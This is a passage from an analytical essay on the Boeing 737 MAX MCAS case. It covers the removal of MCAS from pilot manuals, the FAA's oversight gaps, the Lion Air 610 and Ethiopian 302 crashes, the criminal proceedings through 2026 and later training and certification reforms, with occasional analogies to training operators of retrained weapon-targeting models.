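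The description mattered for training too, because the FAA is more lenient about a new version of a familiar system than about a new system. NG pilots knew speed trim, but they had never flown an aircraft with MCAS, which moved the stabilizer faster and for a different purpose.

### The request to delete MCAS from the manual

At 8:00 a.m. on 30 March 2016, Teal and Keith Leverkuhn, the general manager of the MAX programme, approved the redesign that gave MCAS more power and extended it to low speeds. At 11:16 a.m. Forkner emailed an FAA official in Seattle to ask permission to remove MCAS from the Flight Crew Operations Manual and the training material. He wrote that it was "completely transparent to the flight crew" and worked only "WAY outside of the normal operating envelope". The official, who didn't know about the redesign, agreed.

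The House committee found no evidence that anyone had told Forkner about the redesign by then, so Boeing may not have planned the two events together. Leverkuhn and Teal both said he should have known, but neither was certain that he did. Leverkuhn said he was unaware of the request to delete MCAS, and Teal said he didn't recall it. The committee could not interview Forkner.

Forkner's request would have been much easier to defend a day earlier. One could argue that a function that moved the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees, and only in extreme manoeuvres, was too minor for the Flight Standardization Board to grade, though it still relied on a single sensor. The argument is far weaker for a function that could move the stabilizer by 2.5 degrees at low speed. The FAA's approval in effect covered the name "MCAS" rather than a particular version, so it carried over to the new design without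 a new request. A weapons scheme could make the same mistake if it approved an operator's training for a named function and developers then retrained the model behind it.

In January 2017, Forkner also asked the FAA, on Boeing's behalf, to remove references to MCAS from the MAX's differences tables. Someone had therefore already listed MCAS as a difference.

### Level B, and what pilots received

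The FAA had not always been willing to give Boeing what it wanted. In May 2015 an official in its Seattle Aircraft Evaluation Group, whose Flight Standardization Board evaluated the MAX, wrote that computer-based training would probably be insufficient. The official listed six new systems that might require more, but not MCAS, and thought that one of the six, direct lift control, would need a full flight simulator. Boeing spent much of its effort on the roll command alerting system, which warned pilots about excessive bank. Forkner called failure to get Level B for that system "a planet-killer for the MAX".

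The FAA eventually decided that Boeing had dealt with its concerns about these systems. On 16 August 2016, after the board's test flights, Forkner emailed 40 colleagues to say that the agency had approved Level B differences training. The FAA's provisional letter is dated the following day. In September Boeing gave its technical pilots and training developers an award for helping to obtain the approval.

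Pilots moving from the NG to the MAX received a computer course that the FAA estimated would take about two hours. Boeing had set itself a limit of 16 hours. The FAA didn't require any simulator time, and neither the course nor the operations manual explained MCAS. Pilots' unions at American and Southwest said their members learned only after the Lion Air crash that MCAS could put the aircraft into a dive.

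In July 2014 Forkner and a colleague told Southwest, in two slides of a 75-page presentation, that MCAS would lower the nose automatically at high angles of attack. They were describing the original, weaker design. Southwest didn't pass the information on to its pilots.

Some airlines wanted more training than the FAA required. In June 2017 Forkner told one airline that the only procedural difference between the two aircraft once the engines were running was that the MAX's landing-gear handle had no "off" position. He persuaded at least one customer not to require simulator sessions. The same month, he complained to a colleague that Lion Air might need simulator training to fly the MAX and wrote that he was scrambling to undo this. But simulator sessions might not have taught the pilots about MCAS if the instructors had no reason to include it.

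### Boeing's reasons

Boeing had a better case for leaving MCAS out than its employees' messages suggest. It expected an MCAS malfunction to look to pilots like runaway stabilizer trim, a familiar fault in which the electric motor drives the stabilizer towards one end of its range. Pilots already had a procedure for that fault, which includes using switches to cut off the motor. The procedure works the same way whether a short circuit or software causes the fault, so on this view pilots did not need to know about MCAS to stop it.

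Concern about overloading pilots was also a reasonable argument for leaving MCAS out. Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, told Congress that the company wanted to give pilots the material they needed to fly the aircraft, without trying to teach them system details. A manual that describes every line of software would be useless in an emergency. Leverkuhn also made the usual safety argument for similar handling, that a pilot who flew an NG and a MAX on the same day shouldn't have to keep track of which one they were in.

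The assumption that the two faults would look alike is weak. Runaway trim doesn't usually come with other alarms, whereas a bad angle-of-attack sensor that triggers MCAS can also set off a stall warning and corrupt the airspeed and altitude displays. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing had not tested how these alerts would affect pilots' choice of procedure. Indonesian investigators said that a crew that had not been told about MCAS might mistake its movements for those of speed trim, which are normal.

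Boeing's reasoning was also somewhat circular. In November 2012, after a Boeing test pilot reacted slowly to an MCAS fault in a simulator, an engineer asked colleagues whether pilots with "training/knowledge" of the system would respond quickly enough. If not, Boeing would have to treat the fault as catastrophic and design for that. Later internal documents rated the failure as "hazardous", one step below catastrophic, provided pilots were trained to recognise the runaway. Boeing therefore relied on pilot training to make the design acceptable, but justified not telling pilots about MCAS on the grounds that the design was manageable. Generic training for runaway trim might have satisfied both assumptions, but the engineer had asked about knowledge of MCAS itself, which Boeing later left out of pilots' manuals and training.

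Boeing held to its position after the first crash. In January 2019 one of its officials wrote to the FAA that the differences relating to MCAS "do not affect pilot knowledge, skills, abilities, or flight safety", which is the FAA's test for a difference that needs no training.

### Who knew what

Different people at Boeing and the FAA knew different parts of the story. This table summarises what the House committee found about the period before the first crash:

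| Fact about MCAS | At Boeing | At the FAA |
|---|---|---|
| It existed | Engineers, technical pilots and programme leaders knew | Certification and training staff knew |
| It used one sensor | An authorized representative questioned it in 2015; Teal did not know | Certification documents did not make it clear |
| It could activate repeatedly | A test pilot ran into it in June 2016; Teal did not know | Boeing left its assessment out of the formal certification records |
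| Boeing enlarged it in March 2016 | Teal and Leverkuhn approved the change; it is unclear when Forkner learned of it | Some staff saw it on test flights; the Seattle training officials did not know |
| A test pilot had reacted slowly | Engineers recorded it in six documents from 2015 to 2018; Teal and Leverkuhn did not know | Boeing could find no record of having shared these documents |

Several engineers raised concerns about MCAS. In December 2015 one of them, who was also an authorized representative, asked whether a single sensor failure could affect the system. In June 2016 a test pilot found MCAS working against his attempts to trim the aircraft, and the same engineer recommended an investigation. When another employee asked what would happen if the sensor was faulty, a colleague wrongly answered that MCAS would shut down immediately. Participants in a review meeting on 22 June concluded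 that MCAS did not need to be redesigned to deal with a false reading. Boeing later explained that its experts had expected crews to manage with familiar techniques. The engineers did not report these concerns to the FAA, and no rule specifically required them to.

Teal approved MCAS without knowing three of the facts in the table: the single sensor, the repeated activation and the slow reaction. He was responsible for the MAX's design and certification, but he told the committee that no engineers reported to him directly. A chief engineer on a project this size can't know every detail, but if Teal didn't know how MCAS worked, the technical pilots probably couldn't have relied on the programme's leaders to tell them when it had changed.

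Within the FAA, information about the change to MCAS did not pass from the people who certified the aircraft to the people who set the training. Boeing points out that FAA personnel observed the enlarged MCAS during certification flights, and that it repeatedly told the agency about the wider speed range. The international panel found that Boeing had not updated its certification plans or some of its safety documents to describe the change. Information about MCAS had reached "disconnected groups", which made its implications difficult to recognise. The Seattle officials who had agreed to delete MCAS from the manual could have reconsidered if a colleague had told them what the function now did.

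The FAA had also delegated much of the certification work to Boeing, including 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans by November 2016. It initially kept responsibility for approving two safety analyses that covered MCAS, but delegated these to Boeing late in the process, in December 2016 and January 2017. FAA and Boeing staff wrote 88 issue papers on particular features of the aircraft, none specifically about MCAS. The FAA reviewed the matter after the Lion Air crash, and its draft report acknowledged gaps in what Boeing had provided but identified no breach of the rules.

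### The criminal cases

The committee wrote that it was "difficult to know" whether Boeing had been intentionally deceptive or had shown poor judgement. In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States, but agreed to defer the prosecution for three years. In return, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's training officials about MCAS. It also agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it as compensation to airlines.

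Prosecutors charged only one individual, Forkner. They alleged that he had learned in November 2016 that MCAS worked at low speed and had kept this from the FAA. A jury in Fort Worth, Texas, acquitted him in March 2022. The verdict is in some tension with Boeing's admission, but the jury needed proof of guilt beyond reasonable doubt, whereas Boeing had negotiated its admission as part of a deal to avoid trial.

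Families of the people who died had no part in that deal and challenged it. In October 2022, Judge Reed O'Connor ruled that they had rights as representatives of crime victims. Boeing pleaded not guilty at an arraignment in January 2023, according to the Justice Department's case page, *United States v. Boeing Company*. In 2024 the department decided that Boeing had broken the 2021 agreement, and the company agreed to plead guilty, but O'Connor rejected the plea deal. The San Mateo Daily Journal reports that in May 2025 prosecutors proposed a new deal and asked to withdraw the charge, arguing that a jury might acquit Boeing.

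Under the new agreement, Boeing would pay $1.1 billion and take remedial measures, and the government would not prosecute. O'Connor dismissed the case on 6 November 2025. He wrote that the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability" for the safety of passengers, but that he couldn't block it merely because he disagreed with the government about the public interest (Fortune, 2025).

The criminal charge against Boeing was dismissed without going before a jury, and the families took the matter to a federal appeals court. On 31 March 2026 the Fifth Circuit (2026) agreed with O'Connor that the department had not violated their rights. In May the court declined to rehear the case, saying it had no jurisdiction to review the dismissal (Curley, 2026, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*).

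## Would better training have prevented the two crashes?

Knowing about MCAS would probably have saved Lion Air flight 610, whose crew struggled with it for about eight minutes without knowing that it existed. However, another crew had survived the same fault the day before with no more information. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 is harder to judge, because Boeing and the FAA had already told airlines what the fault looked like and how pilots should respond. Its crash suggests that a page about MCAS in the manual would not always have been enough.

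### The crew who survived

On 28 October 2018 a Lion Air crew took off in the 737 MAX that would crash the next morning. One of its two angle-of-attack sensors was faulty and read about 20 degrees higher than the other. As the nose lifted, the captain's stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, came on and stayed on for the whole flight. The captain's airspeed and altitude displays also disagreed with the first officer's. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for 10 seconds.

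The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) described the crew's response in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), drawing on the preliminary accident reports. The pilots brought the nose back up with the electric trim switches on their control wheels. After doing this several times, they noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself nose-down. The captain switched off the stabilizer's motor, switched it on again, saw the problem return almost at once, and switched it back off. The crew worked through three emergency checklists and trimmed the aircraft by hand until they landed.

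The crew did more or less what Boeing had expected pilots to do, but only after several activations. They stopped the fault by treating the symptom, without knowing the cause. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit was also available to help. Their success shows that a crew could recover, but we can infer little from it about how many crews would.

After landing, the captain told an engineer about the airspeed and altitude disagreements and about a warning light for the system that controls how heavy the column feels. The NTSB's account of that conversation contains no mention of the stick shaker or the stabilizer. Indonesia's accident investigators, the KNKT, concluded in their *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019) that the crew's defect entry was incomplete and that the fault went unrepaired. The next crew took over the aircraft without knowing the remedy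 this crew had found.

### Lion Air 610

The accident crew got the same false reading and the same stick shaker. The first officer asked an air traffic controller for the plane's altitude on radar, and later for its speed. MCAS pushed the nose down twice, and the crew countered it each time with electric trim. They then extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which stopped MCAS.

When the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS started again. It pushed the nose down more than 20 times in the next six minutes. The pilots reversed each movement until the last few, which they only partly countered, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea with 189 people on board. They never used the cutout switches, which the crew of the previous flight had used to regain control.

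There is a very strong case that the missing information would have helped here. The crew had minutes to act, and they repeatedly overcame MCAS for a while. They had even turned it off, apparently by accident, when they extended the flaps. A pilot who knew that MCAS could not operate with the flaps extended would have had an excellent reason to leave them out and land.

Ordinary training might have helped too. The Indonesian investigators found weaknesses in the crew's manual flying, checklist use and communication, some of which had appeared in earlier training. But a crew with these weaknesses would especially benefit from knowing what is wrong with the aircraft.

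### What airlines received in November 2018

Boeing issued a bulletin to airlines on 6 November 2018, and the next day the FAA issued an emergency airworthiness directive that changed the aircraft's flight manual. The directive described the signs of a false angle-of-attack reading, including repeated nose-down trim and a heavier control column. Pilots were to carry out the existing procedure for a runaway stabilizer and leave the stabilizer's electric trim motor off for the rest of the flight. A note added that they could use electric trim to relieve the force on the column before cutting off the motor. Neither document mentioned MCAS, though Boeing described it in a separate message to airlines a few days later.

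Ethiopian Airlines recorded the directive as complied with once it had revised the flight manual. France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, helped analyse the flight recorders and commented on the Ethiopian findings. Its *Accident du Boeing 737 immatriculé ET-AVJ et exploité par Ethiopian Airlines* criticises the airline for relying solely on Logipad, an electronic document system, to tell crews about new systems and procedures. The airline had no way to confirm that pilots had read and understood the notice.

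In the FAA's terms, this was Level A training, but pilots could not safely forget about a fault that had just killed 189 people. Responding to it also required them to combine several skills in real time, which is much closer to Level D.

The airline's regular training schedule didn't make up for this. Ethiopia's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau (EAIB) gives the crew's training records in its *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022). The captain had 8,122 flying hours, 103 of them in the MAX. He had taken the computer-based differences course in July 2018 and passed checks in a MAX simulator on 30 September and 1 October, four weeks before the Lion Air crash. His simulator qualification was valid until 30 March 2019, so he did not have to renew it before the accident on 10 March. The first officer had 361 hours. He had a simulator check on 3 December, after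 the notices, but EAIB lists it only as a proficiency check.

The captain had used a MAX simulator, but before many people outside Boeing and the FAA had heard of MCAS. Similarly, if a weapons unit requalified its operators every six months and developers released a new model the day after a session, the operators would wait almost six months to train on it.

### Ethiopian 302

EAIB reconstructed the flight from the two recorders. The times below are measured from MCAS's first activation. Stabilizer position is in units, and a lower number means more nose-down trim.

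| Seconds | Event | Stabilizer |
|---|---|---|
| −76 | Left sensor fails just after takeoff and the stick shaker starts | 5.6 |
| −37 | Autopilot engages on the third attempt, for about half a minute | 4.6 by the end |
| 0 | MCAS pushes the nose down for 9 seconds | 2.1 |
| 14 | Captain trims up for about 2 seconds | 2.3 |
| 22 | MCAS activates again | |
| 28 | Captain trims up for 9 seconds, which stops MCAS | 2.3 by the end |
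| 35 | First officer suggests the cutout switches | |
| 38 | Crew cuts off the stabilizer's motor | 2.3 |
| 81 | Overspeed warning starts | |
| 109 | First officer tries to trim by hand and soon reports that it isn't working | |
| 191 | Electric trim is working again, so the switches are back on | 2.3 |
| 201 | MCAS activates for about 5 seconds | 1.0 |
| 224 | Recording ends | |

The crew carried out the best-known part of the response, which is more than people sometimes assume. Half a minute after MCAS first moved the stabilizer, the first officer, the more junior pilot, named the correct switches, and the captain agreed. The first officer may have remembered this from the November notice or from the older runaway stabilizer procedure.

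But the crew cut off the trim motor while the stabilizer was still far out of position. The captain's second use of the trim switches had reversed the second MCAS activation but left most of the first uncorrected. For the next two and a half minutes, the crew had to pull on the column with an average force of 94 pounds to hold the nose up. The engines were still at takeoff thrust, so the aircraft kept accelerating.

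The hand wheel hadn't worked and they were tiring, so they switched the motor back on, contrary to the directive. The pilots' trim switches could stop or reverse MCAS at any time, so the captain could have held his until the load came off the column, but the recorder shows only two brief inputs. MCAS activated again five seconds after the second, and 157 people died in the crash.

A reader could have understood every sentence of the notice and still done this. Pilots needed to trim first and then cut off the motor, and the aircraft's speed also mattered, but people remember the instruction to use the cutout switches. Practice would have taught the order much better than a note saying that electric trim "can" be used.

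### Turning the trim wheel

When the stabilizer's motor is off, pilots move the stabilizer by turning a wheel beside their seats, which is connected to the tail by cables. This is easy enough at moderate speed if the aircraft is nearly in trim, but Ethiopian 302 was flying fast and out of trim.

The difficulty comes from how the two moving surfaces at the tail interact. When a pilot pulls on the column, the elevator, a hinged flap behind the stabilizer, swings up. This raises the nose, but the air flowing over the deflected elevator also pushes the stabilizer against the direction the pilot needs to move it. Pulling harder makes the wheel harder to turn. Easing off the column would make the wheel easier to turn but let the nose drop, and the aircraft was only about 3,000 feet above the airfield when the first officer tried to turn the wheel.

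Air loads grow roughly with the square of airspeed. The right-hand display, which was correct, showed 267 knots when MCAS first activated and about 360 knots around the time the first officer tried the wheel, giving up after about five seconds. For the same tail position, the load at the higher speed is (360/267)², or about 1.8, times as large.

Simulator practice at the time might not have prepared him for this. Boeing acknowledged in May 2019 that its MAX simulator software had not correctly reproduced the force needed to turn the wheel in such conditions, and said it had corrected the problem. The simulators also could not properly recreate the sensor fault that had triggered MCAS. A pilot who practised the runaway procedure in a simulator could have concluded that the wheel was a dependable backup at any speed.

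Engineers could recreate some of the problem with other equipment. Investigators and Boeing ran a simulator test in December 2018, three months before Ethiopian 302, according to the South China Morning Post's *Indonesia’s Lion Air crash report calls for redesign of Boeing 737 MAX*. After two MCAS activations that the pilot didn't counter, the column was "too heavy" to move. But such a finding is of little use to airline pilots until it is part of their training. Broderick reports in *ET302 Interim Report Fingers MAX Flight-Control System, Offers No Analysis* that Boeing later planned lessons on the manual trim wheel.

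Weapon simulators could have the same defect in a less visible form. If a simulator still runs version 4's model, or a simplified imitation of version 5's, operators can train for many hours without seeing the mistakes that version 5 makes.

### Four seconds

Boeing's safety analysis assumed, in line with FAA guidance, that a pilot would respond to unwanted MCAS movement within four seconds. A Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and considered the result catastrophic, the House committee found. Both Lion Air crews took about eight seconds, according to the South China Morning Post. On Ethiopian 302, the captain was already pulling on the column when MCAS activated, but he didn't use the electric trim for 14 seconds. These times measure slightly different actions, but all are well above four seconds.

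A few seconds mattered because MCAS moved the stabilizer quickly, at 0.27 degrees per second according to EAIB. A pilot who stopped it after four seconds would have had about 1.1 degrees to undo, compared with 2.4 degrees after nine seconds, which is close to the system's full authority.

The FAA's flight-test guidance supported Boeing's optimism by allowing manufacturers to assume that pilots would take "immediate action" to relieve heavy control forces by trimming, so such forces wouldn't last long. Boeing also assumed that pilots would readily recognise an unwanted movement, could counter it without exceptional skill or strength, and would follow memorised procedures. On that basis it classified an MCAS malfunction in normal flight as "major", two steps below "catastrophic".

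Boeing tested pilots' responses to MCAS in a simulator, but the NTSB found that it tested the wrong situation. Its engineers made the stabilizer move as MCAS would, without simulating a fault that could cause the movement. The test pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column get heavier and noticed the nose drop. They had no stick shaker and no disagreement between their displays, so the stabilizer movement was the only problem they had to notice.

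In a real failure, the other alerts came with MCAS because several computers used the same sensor's reading, as Ethiopia's *ET 302 AIB Interim Investigation Report* (2020) explains. The aircraft checked the sensor mainly for electrical faults and physically impossible angles, so it could accept a plausible reading that was completely wrong.

The pilots therefore had to choose among several procedures while the control column shook and a recorded voice warned them not to lose altitude. The NTSB cited research showing that competing alerts can overload people mentally and narrow their attention. It compared the two crashes to Air France 447, which fell into the Atlantic in 2009 after its crew failed to connect a series of messages with blocked airspeed probes. None of the three MAX crews, including the one that survived, responded as Boeing had assumed.

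The NTSB recommended that Boeing reassess the MAX, taking all possible alerts into account, and change the design, procedures or training where necessary. It also asked the FAA to develop better ways to test assumptions about pilots, and standards for systems that direct a crew to the most urgent action. Training can help pilots manage confusion, but the NTSB clearly didn't regard it as the only remedy or even the main one.

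### Who blames what

EAIB blames the design almost entirely. AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure* quotes its finding that the probable cause was repeated nose-down inputs from MCAS because of a false sensor reading. A summary of the same investigation, *Final Report B38M (ET-AVJ) southeast of Addis Ababa Ethiopia 10 Mar 2019* (2022), adds that the aircraft could not be recovered without an applicable procedure or appropriate training.

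The Indonesian investigators spread the responsibility more widely, across the single sensor, the undisclosed software, the repair failures and the crew. Jeffrey Guzzetti, a former head of the FAA's accident investigation division, told the Los Angeles Times (*Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash*, 2019) that the Indonesian report confirmed Boeing's failure to ensure a safe design and the FAA's lack of oversight.

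At the other end, Leeham News' *Cordell Case for Pilot Error* (2019) attributes the Ethiopian crash to the pilots. It points out that the preliminary Ethiopian report reproduces the Boeing and FAA notices in its appendices, so the airline had the necessary information. This is true, but the argument assumes that pilots can use information in an emergency just because their airline has received it.

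The BEA and the NTSB take a more careful position. Both accept that MCAS contributed to the crash, but they asked EAIB to say more about the crew. The NTSB proposed adding the crew's inadequate use of electric trim and poor management of thrust to the probable cause. It also wanted the report to list, as a contributing factor, the airline's failure to prepare crews to respond as the November notices described. Ethiopia published its final report on 23 December 2022 without appending the BEA's comments. According to the BEA, the report linked to a different version of them from the one it had asked Ethiopia to attach.

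The BEA's criticism of the crew begins with the 76 seconds between the sensor failure and the first MCAS activation. The stick shaker should have led the captain to disconnect the autopilot and the autothrottle, which controls engine power, but he left the autothrottle on and kept trying to engage the autopilot. The BEA says the crew probably never noticed the alerts that airspeed and altitude readings disagreed, and that the first officer seemed overwhelmed from the start.

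This part of the argument is hard to dismiss because the crews did not need to know about MCAS to slow the aircraft. The procedures for a stall warning, unreliable airspeed and a runaway stabilizer differ, but all require pilots to disconnect the autothrottle. The unreliable airspeed checklist also calls for 80 per cent engine power with the flaps extended, and the engines were at about 94 per cent. A crew could have chosen the wrong procedure from these and still had a slower aircraft, a lighter control column and a trim wheel that was easier to turn.

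However, the autothrottle stayed at takeoff power partly because the false sensor reading had disrupted it. EAIB notes that the crew received no explicit alert about this. A small label on the display kept showing "ARM" when it would normally have changed. The captain also wasn't foolish to want the autopilot on, since MCAS could operate only in manual flight, though he probably wasn't thinking of that.

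The BEA also reports that crews in Boeing's engineering simulator found it instinctive to use as much electric trim as they needed against MCAS. This is useful evidence that the aircraft was recoverable, and it makes the EAIB's conclusion look too strong. It is weaker evidence about the captain, because pilots in an MCAS investigation presumably knew what was about to happen.

The investigators even disagree about why the sensor failed. The BEA relies on the sensor manufacturer's tests, which indicated that an object, most likely a bird, broke off the sensor's vane. The EAIB points to electrical and flight-control problems dating from December 2018, and witnesses reported no bird remains. The cause matters for assessing Boeing's manufacturing and Ethiopian's maintenance, but it makes little difference to what the pilots should have known, since MCAS would have responded to the false reading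 the same way in either case.

John Lauber, a former NTSB member, argued in AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* that investigators should have explored more fully why the crew failed to take meaningful action. That seems right, and it need not excuse Boeing, since a crew can make mistakes that a designer should have expected.

### What training could have done with the same design

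A short lesson on what MCAS did and when it operated would probably have been enough to prevent the Lion Air 610 crash. By the time of Ethiopian 302, such a lesson more or less existed, but the crew also needed practice. With the stick shaker going and the displays disagreeing, they would have had to rehearse reducing thrust and holding the trim switch until the column was light before cutting off the motor. Pilots who had done that even once would have had a much better chance. But airlines had few MAX simulators, and those needed correcting before they could be used for this training.

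Across a whole fleet, the number of crashes depends on how often the fault occurs and what share of crews fail to handle it. Training reduces only the share of crews who fail. Pilots differ in experience, health and luck, and if the fault is frequent enough, even a very small share of failures is too many. A design that compares two sensors and doesn't act on their readings when they clearly disagree makes the fault less frequent, whoever is flying.

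The FAA made a similar calculation in a December 2018 risk analysis, which the House committee published. The agency assumed that 99 out of 100 crews would follow the new directive and respond correctly within 10 seconds, which was generous given how long Boeing's test pilot had taken. It still predicted about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if Boeing didn't change MCAS. The FAA allowed the MAX to keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and Ethiopian 302 crashed three months after the analysis.

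## What did regulators change after the crashes?

The FAA let airlines fly the 737 MAX again on 18 November 2020, 20 months after grounding it. By then Boeing had redesigned MCAS so that a single bad sensor could no longer activate it, and the FAA had required every MAX pilot to complete a simulator session. Congress passed a wider reform, the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, in December 2020. The repairs to the aircraft are convincing, but the general rules are weaker because several are only recommendations and one has an exception that Boeing could have tried to use for MCAS.

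### The redesigned MCAS

MCAS now uses both angle-of-attack sensors and won't activate if their readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees (FAA, 2020). On the Lion Air flights the readings differed by about 20 degrees, so this check alone would have kept MCAS from activating.

Boeing also limited MCAS to one activation each time the angle of attack rises. It can act again only after the aircraft has returned to a low angle of attack. In the old design, each time a pilot corrected the trim with the electric switch and released it, MCAS reset and could push the nose down again five seconds later.

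The remaining change limits how far MCAS can move the stabilizer. The old version moved it by a fixed amount regardless of its current position, so repeated activations could move it too far for pilots to counter with the control column. The new software stops while pilots can still control the nose by pulling back on the column. With these changes, the MAX's version is much closer to the one Boeing had already built for the KC-46 tanker.

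MCAS now shuts off when the angle-of-attack sensors disagree. Without it, the control column feels lighter near a stall than FAA rules allow. Boeing and the FAA found in tests that the aircraft's basic stall behaviour meets the rules with or without MCAS, so the change seems worth the lighter feel.

The reviewers also found that a fault inside a flight control computer, though extremely unlikely, could move the stabilizer and require a prompt response from the crew. Boeing added a monitor across the two computers that detects and stops stabilizer commands caused by such a fault. The FAA wanted to ensure that safety after any foreseeable stabilizer failure did not depend on how quickly pilots carried out a checklist. This change matters more than anything in the new training because it largely removes the need to assume that crews will respond within four seconds.

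Boeing also fixed the cockpit alert that warns pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagree. The company had intended the alert to work on every MAX, but it worked only if the airline had bought an optional angle-of-attack indicator.

A panel of specialists from outside the original certification, including some from NASA, judged the redesign safe. Its report, the FAA's *Technical Advisory Board on the Design Change to the B737 MAX* (2020), left a few items open. One, which the board left for Boeing to consider after the MAX returned to service, was whether the checklist for inoperative stabilizer trim should include disconnecting the autothrottle. It is surprising that the board did not treat this as more urgent, because the autothrottle had stayed on at takeoff power on Ethiopian 302.

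### The simulator session

The FAA's first plan for training was much more modest. In April 2019, after both crashes, it published a draft report that added MCAS to ground training but, as AVweb reported, did not require a simulator. The final version of November 2020 bars pilots from flying the MAX until they have completed both ground and simulator training. The FAA lists five exercises, all in high-grade full flight simulators:

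| Exercise | Who flies it | Simulator |
|---|---|---|
| MCAS working normally during a stall, or the approach to one, and the recovery | Each pilot | MAX |
| Runaway stabilizer, using each of Boeing's techniques for trimming by hand | Each pilot | MAX or NG |
| Approach, go-around and level-off while trimming by hand | Each pilot | MAX or NG |
| The new monitor shutting down a bad trim command, followed by a landing | Either pilot | MAX |
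| False high angle-of-attack reading during takeoff, followed by a go-around | Either pilot | MAX |

The runaway stabiliser exercise covers what the Ethiopian crew got wrong. Instructors must emphasise relieving the force on the column with electric trim before using the cutout switches. The takeoff exercise recreates the sounds, displays and vibration that come with a false sensor reading. Both crashes began with a false reading, so it is odd that only one pilot in each pair has to fly this exercise. None of the five exercises includes MCAS activating when it shouldn't, presumably because the new software should prevent that.

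Pilots must repeat the runaway stabilizer, trim and unreliable airspeed training at least every 36 months. The FAA also added simulator training for pilots of the older NG, which has similar alerting, air data and trim systems, according to an FAA notice. The crashes had exposed weaknesses in 737 training that had little to do with MCAS.

The 2020 report finally gives MCAS its own row in the differences table, but lists it as changing neither flight characteristics nor procedures and rates it B/B, the level Boeing had wanted all along. The highest row ordinarily sets the level for the variant, so pilots moving from the NG to the MAX would still have needed no simulator training. To require it, the FAA wrote "(E*) B/B" in the master table, with the asterisk referring to the five exercises. It did not create a separate type rating.

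That decision was sensible, but it didn't follow from the levels, which measure how hard a difference is to learn. A pilot can learn what MCAS does from a short lesson, but needs practice to handle a false sensor reading just after takeoff. If a weapons scheme copied the levels without this exception, operators could get a lecture on a new version without ever practicing how to handle its worst failure.

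### Trying the training on airline crews

In September 2020, regulators from the United States, Canada, Brazil and the European Union met at London's Gatwick Airport to evaluate Boeing's proposed training. Airline crews from all four jurisdictions took part, and the regulators found the training acceptable. Boeing and the FAA separately tested the cockpit and checklists with airline pilots of differing experience, licence level and crew position.

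These trials were a clear improvement on asking test pilots to react to a stabilizer movement with no other alerts. But by then nearly every 737 pilot had probably heard of MCAS, so the trials could test whether the training worked but not how a crew would cope with a function they had never been told about.

Congress required that airline pilots take part in aircraft evaluations. Godlewski, in *FAA Expands Pilot Training Evaluations*, reports that Flight Standardization Boards must now include pilots of varying experience from US and foreign airlines when they evaluate transport aircraft. The FAA's circular applies this requirement to aircraft with 30 or more passenger seats and their cargo versions.

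The FAA's evaluation of the 737-10, the longest MAX, in May and June 2026 gives an idea of what "varying" means in practice. The draft report lists a captain and a first officer licensed in each of the United States, Canada and Ireland, plus two FAA captains. According to the report, the board has no records of pilot experience for any earlier 737, so publishing the list is progress. The least experienced of the eight pilots had 2,600 hours, compared with 361 for the first officer of Ethiopian 302. None of the eight held a licence from Africa or Asia.

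### Rules for the next aircraft

The FAA put most of the general lessons into AC 120-53C, its 2025 circular on these evaluations. In the circular, "must" marks a duty that a regulation already imposes, and "should" marks a recommendation.

| New rule | What went wrong with the MAX | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers disclose systems that act without a pilot's command | FAA training officials did not know that Boeing had enlarged MCAS | Binding, by statute |
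| Manufacturers justify the response times they assume for pilots | Boeing assumed four seconds | Recommendation, with section 115 of the 2020 act behind it |
| Airline pilots of varied experience take part in evaluations | Boeing had tested reactions to MCAS on test pilots | The act binds the FAA |
| Evaluators weigh the changes made over a design's whole life | Boeing had been modifying the 737 since the 1960s | Guidance |
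| Manufacturers provide the data behind findings of "no impact" | Boeing wrote in January 2019 that MCAS did not affect pilots' knowledge or skills | Guidance |

The disclosure rule is the strongest change. Section 105 of the act added it to section 44704 of title 49 of the US Code. Manufacturers must tell the FAA about the functions and failure modes of any system that changes the flight path or airspeed without a command from the crew. The FAA's circular also mentions software that an aircraft needs to meet the handling rules, which describes MCAS almost exactly. Section 44704 also requires flight manuals to describe systems that act without a crew command and explain what to do when they malfunction, so Boeing could hardly ask to remove such a system from the manual today.

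But the law mainly moves information from the manufacturer to the FAA, and news of the enlarged MCAS was not passed on within the agency. Under the circular, manufacturers are to supply the information that the board needs, and the board's division will get it from the certification staff "if necessary". An official who has never heard of a function won't know to ask the certification staff about it.

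The circular's section on pilot response addresses the right problems. It covers failures that a manufacturer rates "major" or worse, and Boeing rated an MCAS malfunction in normal flight "major". It also calls for the information behind any decision to lower a rating, for example from catastrophic to hazardous, because pilots are expected to intervene. Boeing's engineers had relied on that reasoning after a test pilot reacted too slowly in 2012.

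However, both requests cover only failures whose handling has not already been proven or studied through operating history. The limit is reasonable, since testing again how pilots handle an ordinary engine failure would waste time. But Boeing expected an MCAS malfunction to look like a runaway stabilizer, which was long familiar, and could have argued that the history was enough. Developers of a retrained weapon model could similarly describe a new error as a familiar kind of misidentification, and that argument would be hard to check without testing operators.

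The two rules that are only guidance have less force. Under the circular, choosing a suitable base aircraft is "imperative," but for the handling tests of the 737-10 the FAA chose the 737-8, another MAX. That choice is natural for pilots moving within the MAX family, and a separate comparison covers those coming from the NG, but it is still the kind of comparison between similar aircraft that the rule is meant to discourage. Companies should submit the data behind "no impact" findings only "if any" exist, so a company with none can comply by sending none.

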